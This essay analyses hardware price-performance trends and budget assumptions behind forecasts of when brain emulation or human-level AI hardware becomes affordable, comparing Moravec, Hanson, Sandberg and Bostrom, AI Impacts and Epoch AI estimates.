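The $20 million supercomputer that Moravec thought too expensive for one artificial human costs about $760 an hour if it runs round the clock for three years. Moravec was right that this is too much for ordinary work. But the price had to fall only about eightfold to reach $100 an hour, and he waited for it to fall 20,000-fold. He expected machines in that price range to match the brain by about 2008, and at his rates of improvement an eightfold drop takes three to four years. By his own figures, wage parity would therefore arrive around 2011 or 2012.

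### The case for waiting

Moravec's published reason for ignoring supercomputers was that scientists needed them for simulations. That was reasonable in 1998, when only a handful existed and weapons laboratories and codebreakers owned nearly all of them, but it holds only while the machines are scarce. If a machine mind earned more than its hardware cost, a company could buy another supercomputer without taking one away from simulations.

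Moravec gave a better reason when the economist Robin Hanson pressed him on it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). If progress in AI depends on the speed of each researcher's computer, Hanson asked, why not fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers? Moravec replied that giving 1% of AI laboratories everyone's equipment would have gained them about seven years, but the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic, progress would have sped up even with that cut, because a hundredth of the researchers would share a tenth of the money, leaving each with more than before.

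Moravec then made a small model. It assumes that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and that a workstation with full support costs the same. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The hardware budget is fixed at $100 million a year, so if there are fewer researchers, each gets a faster computer.

| Researchers | Computing per researcher per year | Year the hardware is fast enough |
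|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

(Moravec reassigned only the hardware money. Spending the saved salaries on computers as well would gain up to another year.)

He doubted that ten people could do the job in 14 years. He thought of AI research as a repeat of evolution, with much trial and error, where many contributions depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets." Even if the ten succeeded, their AI would cost $10 million a year to run, and few uses would be worth that much.

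This is a serious argument because the price of the finished machine leaves out the work of writing its software, which could take thousands of failed attempts. Hanson replied that the model still had to specify how many trials AI would take, what each would cost, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. If adding researchers never made each of them less productive, the best plan would be to stop work now and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough.

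The model also doesn't support a threshold of $1,000. In year 20, when the thousand researchers succeed, their AI runs on a machine that costs $100,000 a year, the same as a researcher. So in Moravec's own model, AI arrives when the machine's cost matches a human wage. The need for many cheap trials is a reason to wait for that price, but not for one a hundred times lower.

Another reader, David Villa, argued for spending the $20 million right away. He said it would settle whether human-level AI is possible, and that physicists spend far more to test their theories. Another $10 million or $20 million might then buy a machine smarter than people, which could improve itself. Moravec answered that a real project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that nobody with that kind of money thought it would pay off. He compared AI to atomic physics before the Second World War, which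 was a fringe interest until the bomb. He preferred to work patiently toward AI around 2020 rather than campaign for a crash program that might bring it a few years sooner. His forecast depends on funders remaining unconvinced, and it would fail if they changed their minds.

### What each budget dates

In *Billion Dollar Bots*, the economist James Miller argues that prestige would lead some people to pay for a machine mind that costs more than it can earn. The first people to create a working brain emulation would be sure of a place in the history books, so Miller expects many firms and rich individuals to be willing to take a large loss.

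They could also rent the computer instead of buying it. Miller supposes that a group has $300 million and needs 1,000 hours of computing to prove that its emulation works. By renting off-peak capacity, it could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. At that rate, the rent would add up to the purchase price after 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, which is close to what renters of H100 chips paid in early 2026. Miller also expects the first emulation to run slowly, perhaps taking ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Renting and running slowly each cut the necessary budget about tenfold, so together they bring a demonstration forward by two decade times. The rented machines would need connections fast enough to act as one brain, and the emulation would do only 100 hours' worth of thinking, but that might be enough to prove that it works.

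Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, argues that a trillion-dollar attempt with only a 1% chance of success might already be worthwhile for society, since the exclusive right to make emulations for less than most wages would be worth many trillions. But he doubts that anyone could convince investors who control a trillion dollars. If such an attempt cost less than a billion, he expects dozens of groups would try, even if they thought the first emulations would be very expensive to run. His figures cover the whole attempt, whereas a threshold budget usually covers only the hardware.

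Research budgets are smaller. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the standard technical study of the subject, dated emulation by when a project could buy the hardware for $1 million. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) treated the budget as unknown and drew it at random between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely. This range alone spreads the date over the time it takes computing to become a thousand times cheaper.

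The table below uses the formula for the gap between two budgets to show how much earlier each of the other machines would arrive than the $1,000 machine. The decade times come from AI Impacts (4 and 10–16 years) and Epoch AI (5.8 years).

| Event | Hardware budget | Lead at 4 years per tenfold gain | Lead at 5.8 years | Lead at 10–16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration by a state or large firm | $1 billion | 24 years | 35 years | 60–96 years |
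| Machine that costs no more than a $100-an-hour worker | $2.6 million | 14 years | 20 years | 34–55 years |
| Research project | $1 million | 12 years | 17 years | 30–48 years |
| Household machine | $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The research project and the wage-parity machine cost about the same, so their dates are close, but the project produces a single experimental machine in a laboratory, while wage parity is when employers start ordering machines. A forecast that gives only a price of "$1 million" could refer to either event.

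The people who use a hardware budget to predict when emulation will arrive also leave out the cost of scanning a brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* uses $100 billion as the budget for mapping all the connections in a human brain, and projects that the cost could fall to about a dollar per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost about $86 billion, tens of thousands of times as much as the wage-parity computer.

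However, a project has to pay for only one scan per person, and it can then copy the emulation. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggests that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. A project that expected a large enough market could therefore spend far more than $2.6 million on its first machine and still make money.

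How soon a laboratory machine becomes a household one depends on how fast its price falls. In Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, a blog post from about 2009, the price of an AI falls from $1 million in 2020 to $1,000 in 2030 and $1 in 2040. That requires price-performance to improve tenfold every 3.3 years. If each tenfold improvement took 5.8 years, the fall from $1 million to $1,000 would take 17 years instead of ten.

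### AI Impacts' formula for wage parity

AI Impacts turned the wage comparison into a date. It calls hardware "human-level" when it performs as many operations per second as a brain at no greater cost than a person, and calculates the wait as

T = log_R(H / C)

where T is the number of years until that point, H is the number of FLOP/s per dollar that hardware must reach, C is the number that it offers now, and R is the factor by which performance per dollar grows each year. The logarithm counts how many years of growth at rate R it takes to get from C to H.

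H comes from the $2.6 million budget. AI Impacts took the brain to perform between 1 × 10¹⁶ and 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and dividing by $2.6 million gives 0.4 × 10¹⁰ to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. For C, it found that cheap hardware in 2017 offered between 0.3 × 10⁹ and 30 × 10⁹. R was between 1.16 and 1.78, or growth of 16% to 78% a year. The two extreme dates are

earliest: log₁.₁₆(0.4 × 10¹⁰ / 30 × 10⁹) = log₁.₁₆(0.13) = −14 years

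latest: log₁.₁₆(13 × 10¹⁰ / 0.3 × 10⁹) = log₁.₁₆(433) = 41 years

A negative answer means that hardware had already passed the threshold, in this case around 2003. The latest date is 2058.

Both endpoints use the slow growth rate, which gives the widest range. If hardware improves slowly, it crossed any threshold it has already passed longer ago, and it will take longer to reach any threshold still ahead. With R at 1.78, the same values of H and C give a range of −3.5 to 10.5 years, so using the slow rate widens the range from 14 years to 55.

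With growth fixed at a factor of 1.16 per year, the hundredfold uncertainty about computer prices in 2017 accounts for 31 of the 55 years, and uncertainty about the brain's computing power accounts for the other 24. The brain's share is smaller because AI Impacts' range for it comes from a single method, which compares how fast brains and computers pass signals around internally, and leaves out any doubt about the method itself. When AI Impacts replaced the endpoints with full probability distributions, it got −14 to 22 years with this narrow range for the brain and −31 to 99 years with a much wider set of estimates. The brain estimate therefore matters most once rival methods are included, and slow growth increases the number of years that any disagreement about it adds.

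AI Impacts gave the narrow estimates 60% of the weight and the wide ones 40%. It concluded that hardware had a 30% chance of having reached wage parity by 2017, a 45% chance of reaching it between then and 2040, and a 25% chance of taking longer.

The brain estimates are far apart when converted into wages at Grace's 2015 prices. One FLOP/s then cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour, and Grace expected the price to keep falling tenfold every four years.

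| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Price per hour in 2015 | Year it reaches $100 an hour, as projected in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | About 2009 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry within neurons | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

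The last column was soon out of date. Two years later, AI Impacts estimated that the tenfold improvement would take 10 to 16 years, which would move the 2027 date to between 2045 and 2063.

The price also depends on which computer capability a forecaster measures. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) also estimated the price of matching the brain's internal communication, using a benchmark for how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. By that measure, brain-equivalent hardware cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015, far above any ordinary wage. Enough disk space to store the contents of a brain cost less than ten cents an hour.

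Grace observed that if Moravec's estimate were right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have happened. An earlier Foresight Institute post had put brain-level hardware at a similar price, $25,000 to $250,000, which is at most a tenth of the wage-parity budget. Nobody had a machine mind to run on such hardware, so either Moravec's figure was too low or cheap hardware wasn't enough.

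Hardware is still too expensive for emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. That cost would fall to $100 an hour in 13 to 17 years if price-performance improved tenfold every 5.8 years.

### When emulations start to change the economy

Hanson's economic argument about emulation makes the $1,000 threshold look even less relevant. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagined an upload, his word for an emulated person, deciding whether to copy herself. The copy could borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages, so nobody would need $2.6 million in savings. Investors would lend whenever the expected wages covered the repayments and the copy's minimum living costs.

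In a July 2000 mailing-list post, *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson argued that companies would be able to run uploads for less than current wages well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. He therefore expected most of the first uploads to be corporate projects.

Hanson thinks an emulation has little direct value if it costs more than any human wage, after adjusting for its speed. Sales would start when the cost fell substantially below wages in some profession whose members were available to scan, and it might then take months or years to get regulatory approval and reorganize workplaces. Because wages differ between professions, there is no single wage threshold. By the three-year calculation, a machine that replaces a $1,000-an-hour specialist is worth $26 million, and one that replaces a $10-an-hour worker is worth about $260,000.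 Machines would reach the lower price two decade times after the higher one, or 8 to 32 years later.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the argument into a standard model of economic growth. The model includes a cost that the $2.6 million figure handles only roughly, which is that anyone who buys a computer today could get it cheaper by waiting. For the purchase to pay, the machine must earn

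yearly earnings = purchase price × (interest rate + yearly rate at which computer prices fall)

As long as human workers produce less than this, investors in the model build ordinary computers but no machine minds. These computers make human labor more valuable, and wages rise with the economy.

A machine that earns $100 an hour round the clock makes $876,000 a year. With interest at 5% and AI Impacts' slow rate of hardware improvement, it is worth buying for up to about $4.4 million. At the fast rate, the limit is about $1.4 million because the machine loses value more quickly. Hanson's model assumes that hardware never wears out, so the true limits are somewhat lower. AI Impacts' $2.6 million lies between the two, and a threefold difference in price moves the date by only half a decade.

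Once machine minds are worth building, investors can add as many as the market will take, and competition pushes the wage for any work they can do down to the cost of the hardware. Wages for that work then fall as fast as computer prices, except in jobs where customers will pay extra for a human. If computer prices halve every two years, economic growth in the model rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The size of this increase depends on easily disputed assumptions, such as that new machines can be built and put to work instantly. The order of events is more robust because it depends only on cheap copying and competition.

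At that pace, the price of a machine mind would take about 23 years to fall from $2.6 million to $1,000. In Hanson's model, the wage for work that a machine can do would fall by the same factor over that time, from $100 an hour to about four cents. Machine minds would already have been transforming the economy for two decades by the time one cost $1,000.

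## Why do the two measures give different dates for the same brain?

Bostrom and Moravec both used an estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain, yet their dates are about two decades apart. Bostrom extrapolated the speed of the fastest supercomputer and predicted it would reach that level between 2004 and 2008. Moravec predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach it in the 2020s.

The difference in budget explains nearly all of the gap between the dates. The top machine that Bostrom priced at $94 million in late 1997 cost 94,000 times as much as Moravec's $1,000 machine. At Bostrom's doubling times of 12 to 18 months, price-performance takes 17 to 25 years to improve that much. Adding those years to his dates gives about 2021 to 2033 for the $1,000 machine, close to Moravec's forecast.

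Bostrom's dates for his upper estimate of 10¹⁷ are 2015 to 2024, but he thought Moore's law had little predictive power after about 2012.

A decade later, Sandberg and Bostrom published both kinds of date in their roadmap for whole brain emulation. For an emulation that needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the trend for commodity computers gave 2042 and the trend for supercomputers gave 2019. Both columns of dates are headed "$1 million", but the supercomputer dates only make sense for a machine that costs about $100 million.

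### How much detail an emulation needs

The computing power that an emulation needs depends on how much of the brain's biology it has to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions between molecules. They informally polled experts at a workshop they held in Oxford in 2007, and most expected emulation to require a level between 4 and 6.

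| Level | What the software tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | The same, plus the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ |

Each figure is the number of things to track multiplied by the operations each one needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. For level 5, the assumed values are 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations per compartment per step and 10,000 steps per second, which gives 10²² operations per second.

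The published figure of 10¹⁸ for level 4 seems to contain an error, because the listed inputs of 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 10¹⁹. Using 10¹⁹ would delay the commodity date by about six years and the supercomputer date by about four. The calculations below use the published 10¹⁸.

The poll's participants disagreed about how much detail is necessary. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two others thought the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9, where the software tracks the states of individual proteins. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating a human brain in biophysical detail and in real time would take an exascale computer (10¹⁸ FLOP/s or more), a speed that Sandberg and Bostrom had thought was enough only for the simpler spiking models. Such estimates are difficult partly because neuroscientists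 still have a poor idea of how many synapses a neuron has in each part of the human brain.

### Three hardware trends

Sandberg and Bostrom considered three ways to extrapolate hardware. The first uses the price-performance of commodity computers:

millions of FLOP/s per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (year − 2007) / 5.6)

Over the whole history of electronic computers, MIPS per dollar has grown tenfold every 5.6 years. Dividing this by 0.88 converts the trend from MIPS to FLOP/s, which was found to grow slightly more slowly, and gives tenfold growth every 6.4 years.

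The second trend is the raw speed of large machines. They used the 500th-fastest supercomputer rather than the fastest, because they thought a serious emulation project would very likely have access to a machine in the top 500. That machine cost around $10 million and performed about 9 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 2008. The speed of the 500th-ranked machine was growing tenfold every 3.9 years, a rate that would bring it to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s around 2028. They didn't use this trend for their published dates.

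The third is the price-performance of supercomputers:

millions of FLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((year − 2008) / 3.7)

They had no series of prices to fit, because buyers and sellers seldom publish what supercomputers cost. Instead they used one price, about $100 million for Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that led the June 2008 TOP500 ranking with 1.026 petaFLOP/s. The decade time of 3.7 years comes from the TOP500 rankings, which record speed but not price. Their supercomputer price-performance figure is therefore raw speed divided by a constant $100 million, and is accurate only as long as top machines keep costing about that much.

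They published dates from the first and third trends, calling the commodity trend cautious and the supercomputer trend optimistic.

| Requirement | Commodity computers | Supercomputers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (spiking neurons) | 2042 | 2019 | 23 years |
| 10²² FLOP/s (electrophysiology) | 2068 | 2033 | 35 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP/s (metabolites) | 2087 | 2044 | 43 years |

### What the supercomputer dates measure

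The commodity date for 10¹⁸ follows from the formula and a budget of $1 million. In 2007, that sum bought 2.33 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so

10¹⁸ / (2.33 × 10¹²) = 429,000, or 5.63 factors of ten

5.63 × 6.36 years = 35.8 years, which gives late 2042

The supercomputer formula with the same $1 million doesn't give 2019. In 2008, it gives 1.026 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for that sum, so

10¹⁸ / (1.026 × 10¹³) = 97,500, or 4.99 factors of ten

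4.99 × 3.7 years = 18.5 years, which gives mid-2026

To get 2019, the calculation has to start from the speed of the whole Roadrunner:

10¹⁸ / (1.026 × 10¹⁵) = 975, or 2.99 factors of ten

2.99 × 3.7 years = 11.1 years, which gives early 2019

Sandberg and Bostrom gave dates for eight levels of detail, with requirements from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. A projection from Roadrunner's full speed, rounded down to the year, gives all eight of their supercomputer dates, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. An actual $1 million budget would make each date 7.4 years later. The same method with a $1 million budget does give all eight commodity dates, so only the supercomputer column is mislabeled.

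For the lowest requirement, 10¹⁵, the supercomputer column gives 2008, and a footnote cites Roadrunner as the machine that had met that requirement. But Roadrunner cost a hundred times the $1 million in the heading.

They also say to subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates for a "Manhattan project" that spends $1 billion. This would be correct if the dates were for $1 million machines, as the heading says, because spending a thousand times more is equivalent to waiting for three tenfold improvements, at 3.7 years each. But the dates don't match the heading. Subtracting 11.1 years from 2019 implies that $1 billion could have bought 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2008, when at Roadrunner's price it would have bought about 10¹⁶.

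The published dates are for the raw speed of a machine costing about $100 million. It is unclear whether the column was meant to show when the world's best machine could emulate a brain and was mislabeled, or whether the figures should have been divided by Roadrunner's price. For a real budget of $1 million, the three supercomputer dates become 2026, 2041 and 2052.

The label has misled later readers. Grace (2015) cited both columns as the years when a $1 million project could buy enough hardware, and described them as extrapolations of retail and supercomputer prices. Her own wage-based projections of 2027, 2043 and 2055 are within three years of the corrected supercomputer dates, so they fit the roadmap's price formula better than the dates she quoted from the roadmap do.

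### Splitting the gap

Before rounding, the commodity and supercomputer dates for 10¹⁸ are 23.8 years apart because the supercomputer calculation assumes a larger budget, starts from more computing per dollar, and uses a faster growth rate.

| Difference | Commodity | Supercomputer | Years it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1 million | $100 million | 7.4 to 12.7 |
| FLOP/s per dollar in 2008 | 3.3 million | 10.3 million | 1.8 to 3.1 |
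| Time for a tenfold gain | 6.4 years | 3.7 years | 8.0 to 14.6 |

The last column gives ranges because the three differences interact. A budget 100 times larger saves 12.7 years at the commodity growth rate but only 7.4 at the supercomputer rate. Faster growth saves more time when more growth is needed, so its share is largest if it is counted before the budget. Splitting the interactions evenly gives about 10 years for the budget, 2.5 for the starting level and 11 for the growth rate.

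The difference in growth rates matters more for more detailed emulations. Because the two columns use different rates, every tenfold increase in the requirement adds 2.7 years to the gap between their dates. At a requirement of 10²⁵, the gap is over 42 years, and the difference in growth rates accounts for around 70% of it.

The starting level's small share depends on which machines represent each trend. In 2007 and 2008, a dollar bought about 2 million FLOP/s in a large Sun mainframe and about 21 million in Microwulf, a small homemade cluster. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate about whether consumer graphics chips already cost as little as $0.20 per billion FLOP/s, or 5 *billion* FLOP/s per dollar. If an emulation could use such chips efficiently, the commodity date for 10¹⁸ would move from 2042 to about 2023, even with the same budget and growth rate.

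### Why the largest machines grew faster

The growth rates in the two columns can't both hold for long. If they did, by 2042 a supercomputer would provide more than 20,000 times as much computing per dollar as a commodity computer. Nobody would then buy commodity computers for heavy calculation. Also, by 2008 most supercomputers already used the same kinds of processor as ordinary computers.

The largest machines did get faster at an unusual rate, mainly because their builders kept adding processors. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, analyzed the ranking that three of them edit. Until 2008, the speed of the listed machines grew by a factor of 1.91 a year. To find out why, they looked at new machines built from ordinary processors, without special accelerators. The performance of each processor grew 1.45-fold a year, and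 the average number of processors in a machine grew 1.29-fold:

1.45 × 1.29 = 1.87

Better processors alone would have made the machines ten times faster every 6.2 years. Adding more processors as well cut this to 3.7 years, the figure Sandberg and Bostrom used. After 2008, however, the number of processors grew by only about 7% a year, and the slowest machine on the list improved 1.55-fold a year instead of 1.91-fold. This slowdown is one reason why the supercomputer dates turned out too early.

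Budgets for the fastest supercomputers hardly rose, even though more processors usually cost more money. Besides the $94 million machine, Bostrom mentions one that IBM was to deliver in 2000 for $85 million, and Roadrunner cost about $100 million in 2008. After inflation, these prices are flat or slightly falling. Three prices are weak evidence, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the historical TOP500 as a list of mostly government-funded projects whose budgets rose slowly.

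Laboratories could afford more processors because they switched to cheaper ones. *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005) describes how clusters, which link many standard computers into one machine, became the most common type of machine in the ranking. The number of clusters in the top 500 rose from 7 in November 1999 to 294 five years later, and the number of machines with Intel processors rose from 6 to 318 in four years. For programs that don't need much communication between processors, clusters offered roughly ten times as much computing per dollar as traditional supercomputers. A laboratory can make this switch only once, but if the number of processors in a machine grows 1.29-fold a year, a tenfold saving pays for about nine years of growth at a constant budget.

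To save power and space, IBM built Blue Gene/L from slower processors meant for embedded devices and planned to combine up to 128,000 of them. A version a quarter of the planned size ranked first on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2004.

A larger budget can raise raw speed without improving price-performance. Japan's Earth Simulator, completed in 2002, cost about $500 million, including its building, and used custom processors to reach a peak of 40 teraFLOP/s. It reached 35.9 teraFLOP/s on the official test, about five times the 7.2 teraFLOP/s of the fastest machine in the 2001 ranking. But it delivered only about 80,000 FLOP/s per dollar, while the $85 million IBM machine was to deliver about 118,000 two years earlier.

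### Different periods, different growth rates

If supercomputers improved by using mass-produced processors, commodity computers should have improved about as fast per dollar. The roadmap's data suggest that they did. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the commodity data in 20-year stretches and found that a tenfold gain in MIPS per dollar took between 3.5 and 8.7 years. Growth was fastest in the most recent period and slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because manufacturers were then selling cheap home computers with weak processors.

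The published commodity dates use the long-run average of 5.6 years, which includes the slow decades. The supercomputer dates use rankings that began in 1993, so they reflect only the fast recent years. Over comparable periods the two trends are much closer:

| Period | Commodity price-performance | Speed of the fastest machines |
|---|---|---|
| Since about the 1940s or 1950s | Tenfold in 5.6 years | Tenfold in about 5 years |
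| Since about 1990 | Tenfold in 3.5 years | Tenfold in 3.7 years |

(The commodity figures are in MIPS, and converting them to FLOP/s makes them about 14% longer. The long-run figure for the fastest machines comes from Strohmaier and colleagues, who found in 2005 that speed had grown about a hundredfold per decade.)

The gap shrinks from 23 years to three when both trends use recent rates and the same budget. At 3.5 years per tenfold gain in MIPS, or 4 years in FLOP/s, $1 million of commodity hardware reaches 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2029. The supercomputer formula gives 2026 for the same $1 million. The remaining difference is smaller than the uncertainty from the starting prices.

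The 2029 date depends on the fast growth of the 1990s and early 2000s continuing, while the long-run average depends on slow decades returning, so 2029 isn't necessarily a better forecast than 2042. Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for the commodity decade time in MIPS, which puts the date for a $1 million machine between 2029 and 2062. The choice of period can therefore move a date by more than the gap between the two published columns.

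### When budgets drive raw speed

Larger budgets explain most of the growth in the speed of top machines during the AI boom, but little of it between 1997 and 2008. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and 2025. The leading ones became 2.5 times as fast each year, because their builders used 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast as the year before. Their hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year, after inflation.

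Raw speed grows 2.5-fold a year and budgets grow 1.9-fold, so price-performance, or speed per dollar, grows about 1.3-fold. At these rates, raw speed improves tenfold in two and a half years, while price-performance takes more than eight. Rising budgets account for about 70% of the growth in raw speed on a logarithmic scale.

In early 2019 the leading machine was Summit, a US government supercomputer that cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. In March 2025 it was Colossus, which the AI company xAI built for about $7 billion. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit and cost 35 times as much. Progress per dollar looks slower between these two machines than in the overall trend, partly because Summit was well ahead of other machines of its time. Pilz and colleagues warn that their cost estimates can be off by a factor of three and their data cover only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputing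 capacity.

A raw-speed forecast that extrapolates from the leading AI machines of 2025 therefore assumes that budgets will keep nearly doubling every year, whereas one that extrapolated from the top machines of 2008 assumed that someone would keep spending about $100 million. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the leading machine of June 2030 would cost about $200 billion if the current trend continues.

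### A forecast with an explicit budget

Sandberg's 2014 model of brain emulation avoids the roadmap's ambiguity because it multiplies a stated budget by computing per dollar. Sandberg used it to simulate 100,000 possible futures. For each one, the model randomly drew a level of detail for the emulation, a budget and a curve for future price-performance, then calculated the year when the budget would buy enough computing. It also drew dates for brain scanning and neuroscience, and emulation arrived once the computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

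Sandberg used S-shaped curves, which eventually level off, and found that emulation arrives by 2064 in half of the futures where it arrives at all. When he used plain exponential curves instead, the median moved to 2115. The S-shaped curves gave the earlier date despite their ceiling because they could follow the faster growth after 2000, whereas the exponentials stayed close to the slower long-run average. This is the same problem as with the roadmap's commodity trend, and here it moves the date by half a century.

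In about 20% of the futures with S-shaped curves, hardware never becomes good enough, because price-performance levels off and the budget can't go above $1 billion. Hanson's main objection, on his blog Overcoming Bias, was that Sandberg had assumed the cost of computing would soon stop falling relative to the funding an emulation project could ever get. Even if a dollar never bought any more computing, a richer society could still build a faster machine by spending more.

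## How fast does price-performance improve, and can the trend be trusted?

Since the 1940s, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every five years, or about 60% a year, but few individual decades match that average. Growth was about 80% a year in the 1980s and 1990s and perhaps as low as 15% in the 2010s. For AI chips, Epoch AI estimates growth of 49% a year since 2023. A forecaster's choice of rate can move a predicted date by decades.

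### Eighty years of measurements

The economist William Nordhaus published an influential long-run estimate of price-performance growth in 2001. Old and new computers execute different instructions, so he converted each machine's speed into standard operations, a weighted mix of additions and multiplications. A million of these per second is roughly 1 MIPS. According to AI Impacts' summary of his figures, price-performance grew 55% a year from 1940 after inflation. The rate was below 30% in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% from 1980 on.

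Other long series give similar averages, but some share a source. Much of Nordhaus's data came from Moravec's book *Mind Children*, as did most of the series that Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber extended to 2014. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate data set and estimated that a tenfold gain in MIPS per dollar takes 5.6 years, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 5.9. They had less data for FLOP/s, and their estimate was 7.7 years, with an interval of 6.5 to 9.2.

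A fourth source is Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware that could perform a billion FLOP/s at various dates, which implies a tenfold gain every four years. AI Impacts found this list dubious. Its researchers spent half an hour trying to confirm the 2015 entry and failed, and the entry was more than ten times cheaper than any price they could find themselves. (The former chip designer who argued that growth has been slowing since 2003 took his figures from a Wikipedia list too, so his calculation deserves the same caution.)

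Errors of this size hardly matter over eighty years. Grace (2017) points out that a long trend covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, so the line still looks right even if each data point is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Over a few years, total progress may be half an order of magnitude, which noise in the data can hide completely.

For recent years, Grace looked for cleaner data and chose the theoretical speeds of graphics processors and a collection of PassMark benchmark scores. Both indicated that a tenfold gain in price-performance was now taking about twelve years, up from about four. AI Impacts' full range was 10 to 16 years. She called the finding tentative, partly because computing in 2017 often looked much cheaper than older trends predicted, which is odd if progress had slowed.

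In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI studied a much larger sample, of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. This is faster than AI Impacts' result but slower than the rates of the 1990s. The researchers measured 32-bit arithmetic, which one of them later conceded was the wrong choice for AI because it leaves out the specialized circuits and low-precision formats that account for much of the recent improvement.

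| Measurement | Hardware and period | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers of all kinds, 1940–2001 | 55% | 5.3 years |
| Nordhaus | The same, 1960s and 1970s | Under 30% | Over 8.8 years |
| Nordhaus | The same, from 1980 | About 80% | 3.9 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Ordinary processors, 2000–2014 | 77% | 4 years |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest hardware, 2011–2017 | 15–26% | 10–16 years |
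| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 graphics processors, 2006–2021 | 33% | 8.2 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 49% | 5.8 years |

### How Epoch AI gets 49%

Most earlier studies plotted one point per product, so a chip that sold a thousand units counted as much as one that sold a million. Epoch AI instead estimates what all buyers together got for their money in each quarter:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

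Both sums cover 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, so the result is the chips' average performance per dollar, weighted by spending. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but buyers spent under $2 billion of their roughly $60 billion on it. They spent $48 billion on NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300, which offered 1.8 and 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, so the average was about 2.3 times the H100's.

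A dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing performance at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023, and nearly all of the gain came in the second half of that period. A chip doesn't get faster after its release, but its price can fall. The H100's price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 over almost three years, which made it about 25% better value after inflation. Average price-performance therefore improves mainly when buyers switch to a new generation. Until autumn 2024 they were buying H100s and H200s, and price-performance grew by only 6% a year. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation then rose from zero to 79% of spending in five quarters, and price-performance roughly doubled each year.

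This makes short samples unreliable. A trend fitted in mid-2024 would have implied that a tenfold gain takes 40 years, while one fitted only to the following year and a half would have implied 3.3 years.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year, which means a tenfold gain takes between 4.5 and 7.5 years. At those rates, the price of a $100 million machine would fall to $1,000 in 23 to 37 years. The interval comes from resampling the twelve quarters of data, so it covers uncertainty in the fitted trend but not the chance that the next generation of chips will improve less than expected. The estimate also depends on fitting a line to all the quarters, since growth calculated from the first and last alone is about 40% a year. The first quarter of 2023 was unusually good value, with almost a third of the money going to chips that offered more performance per dollar than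 the H100.

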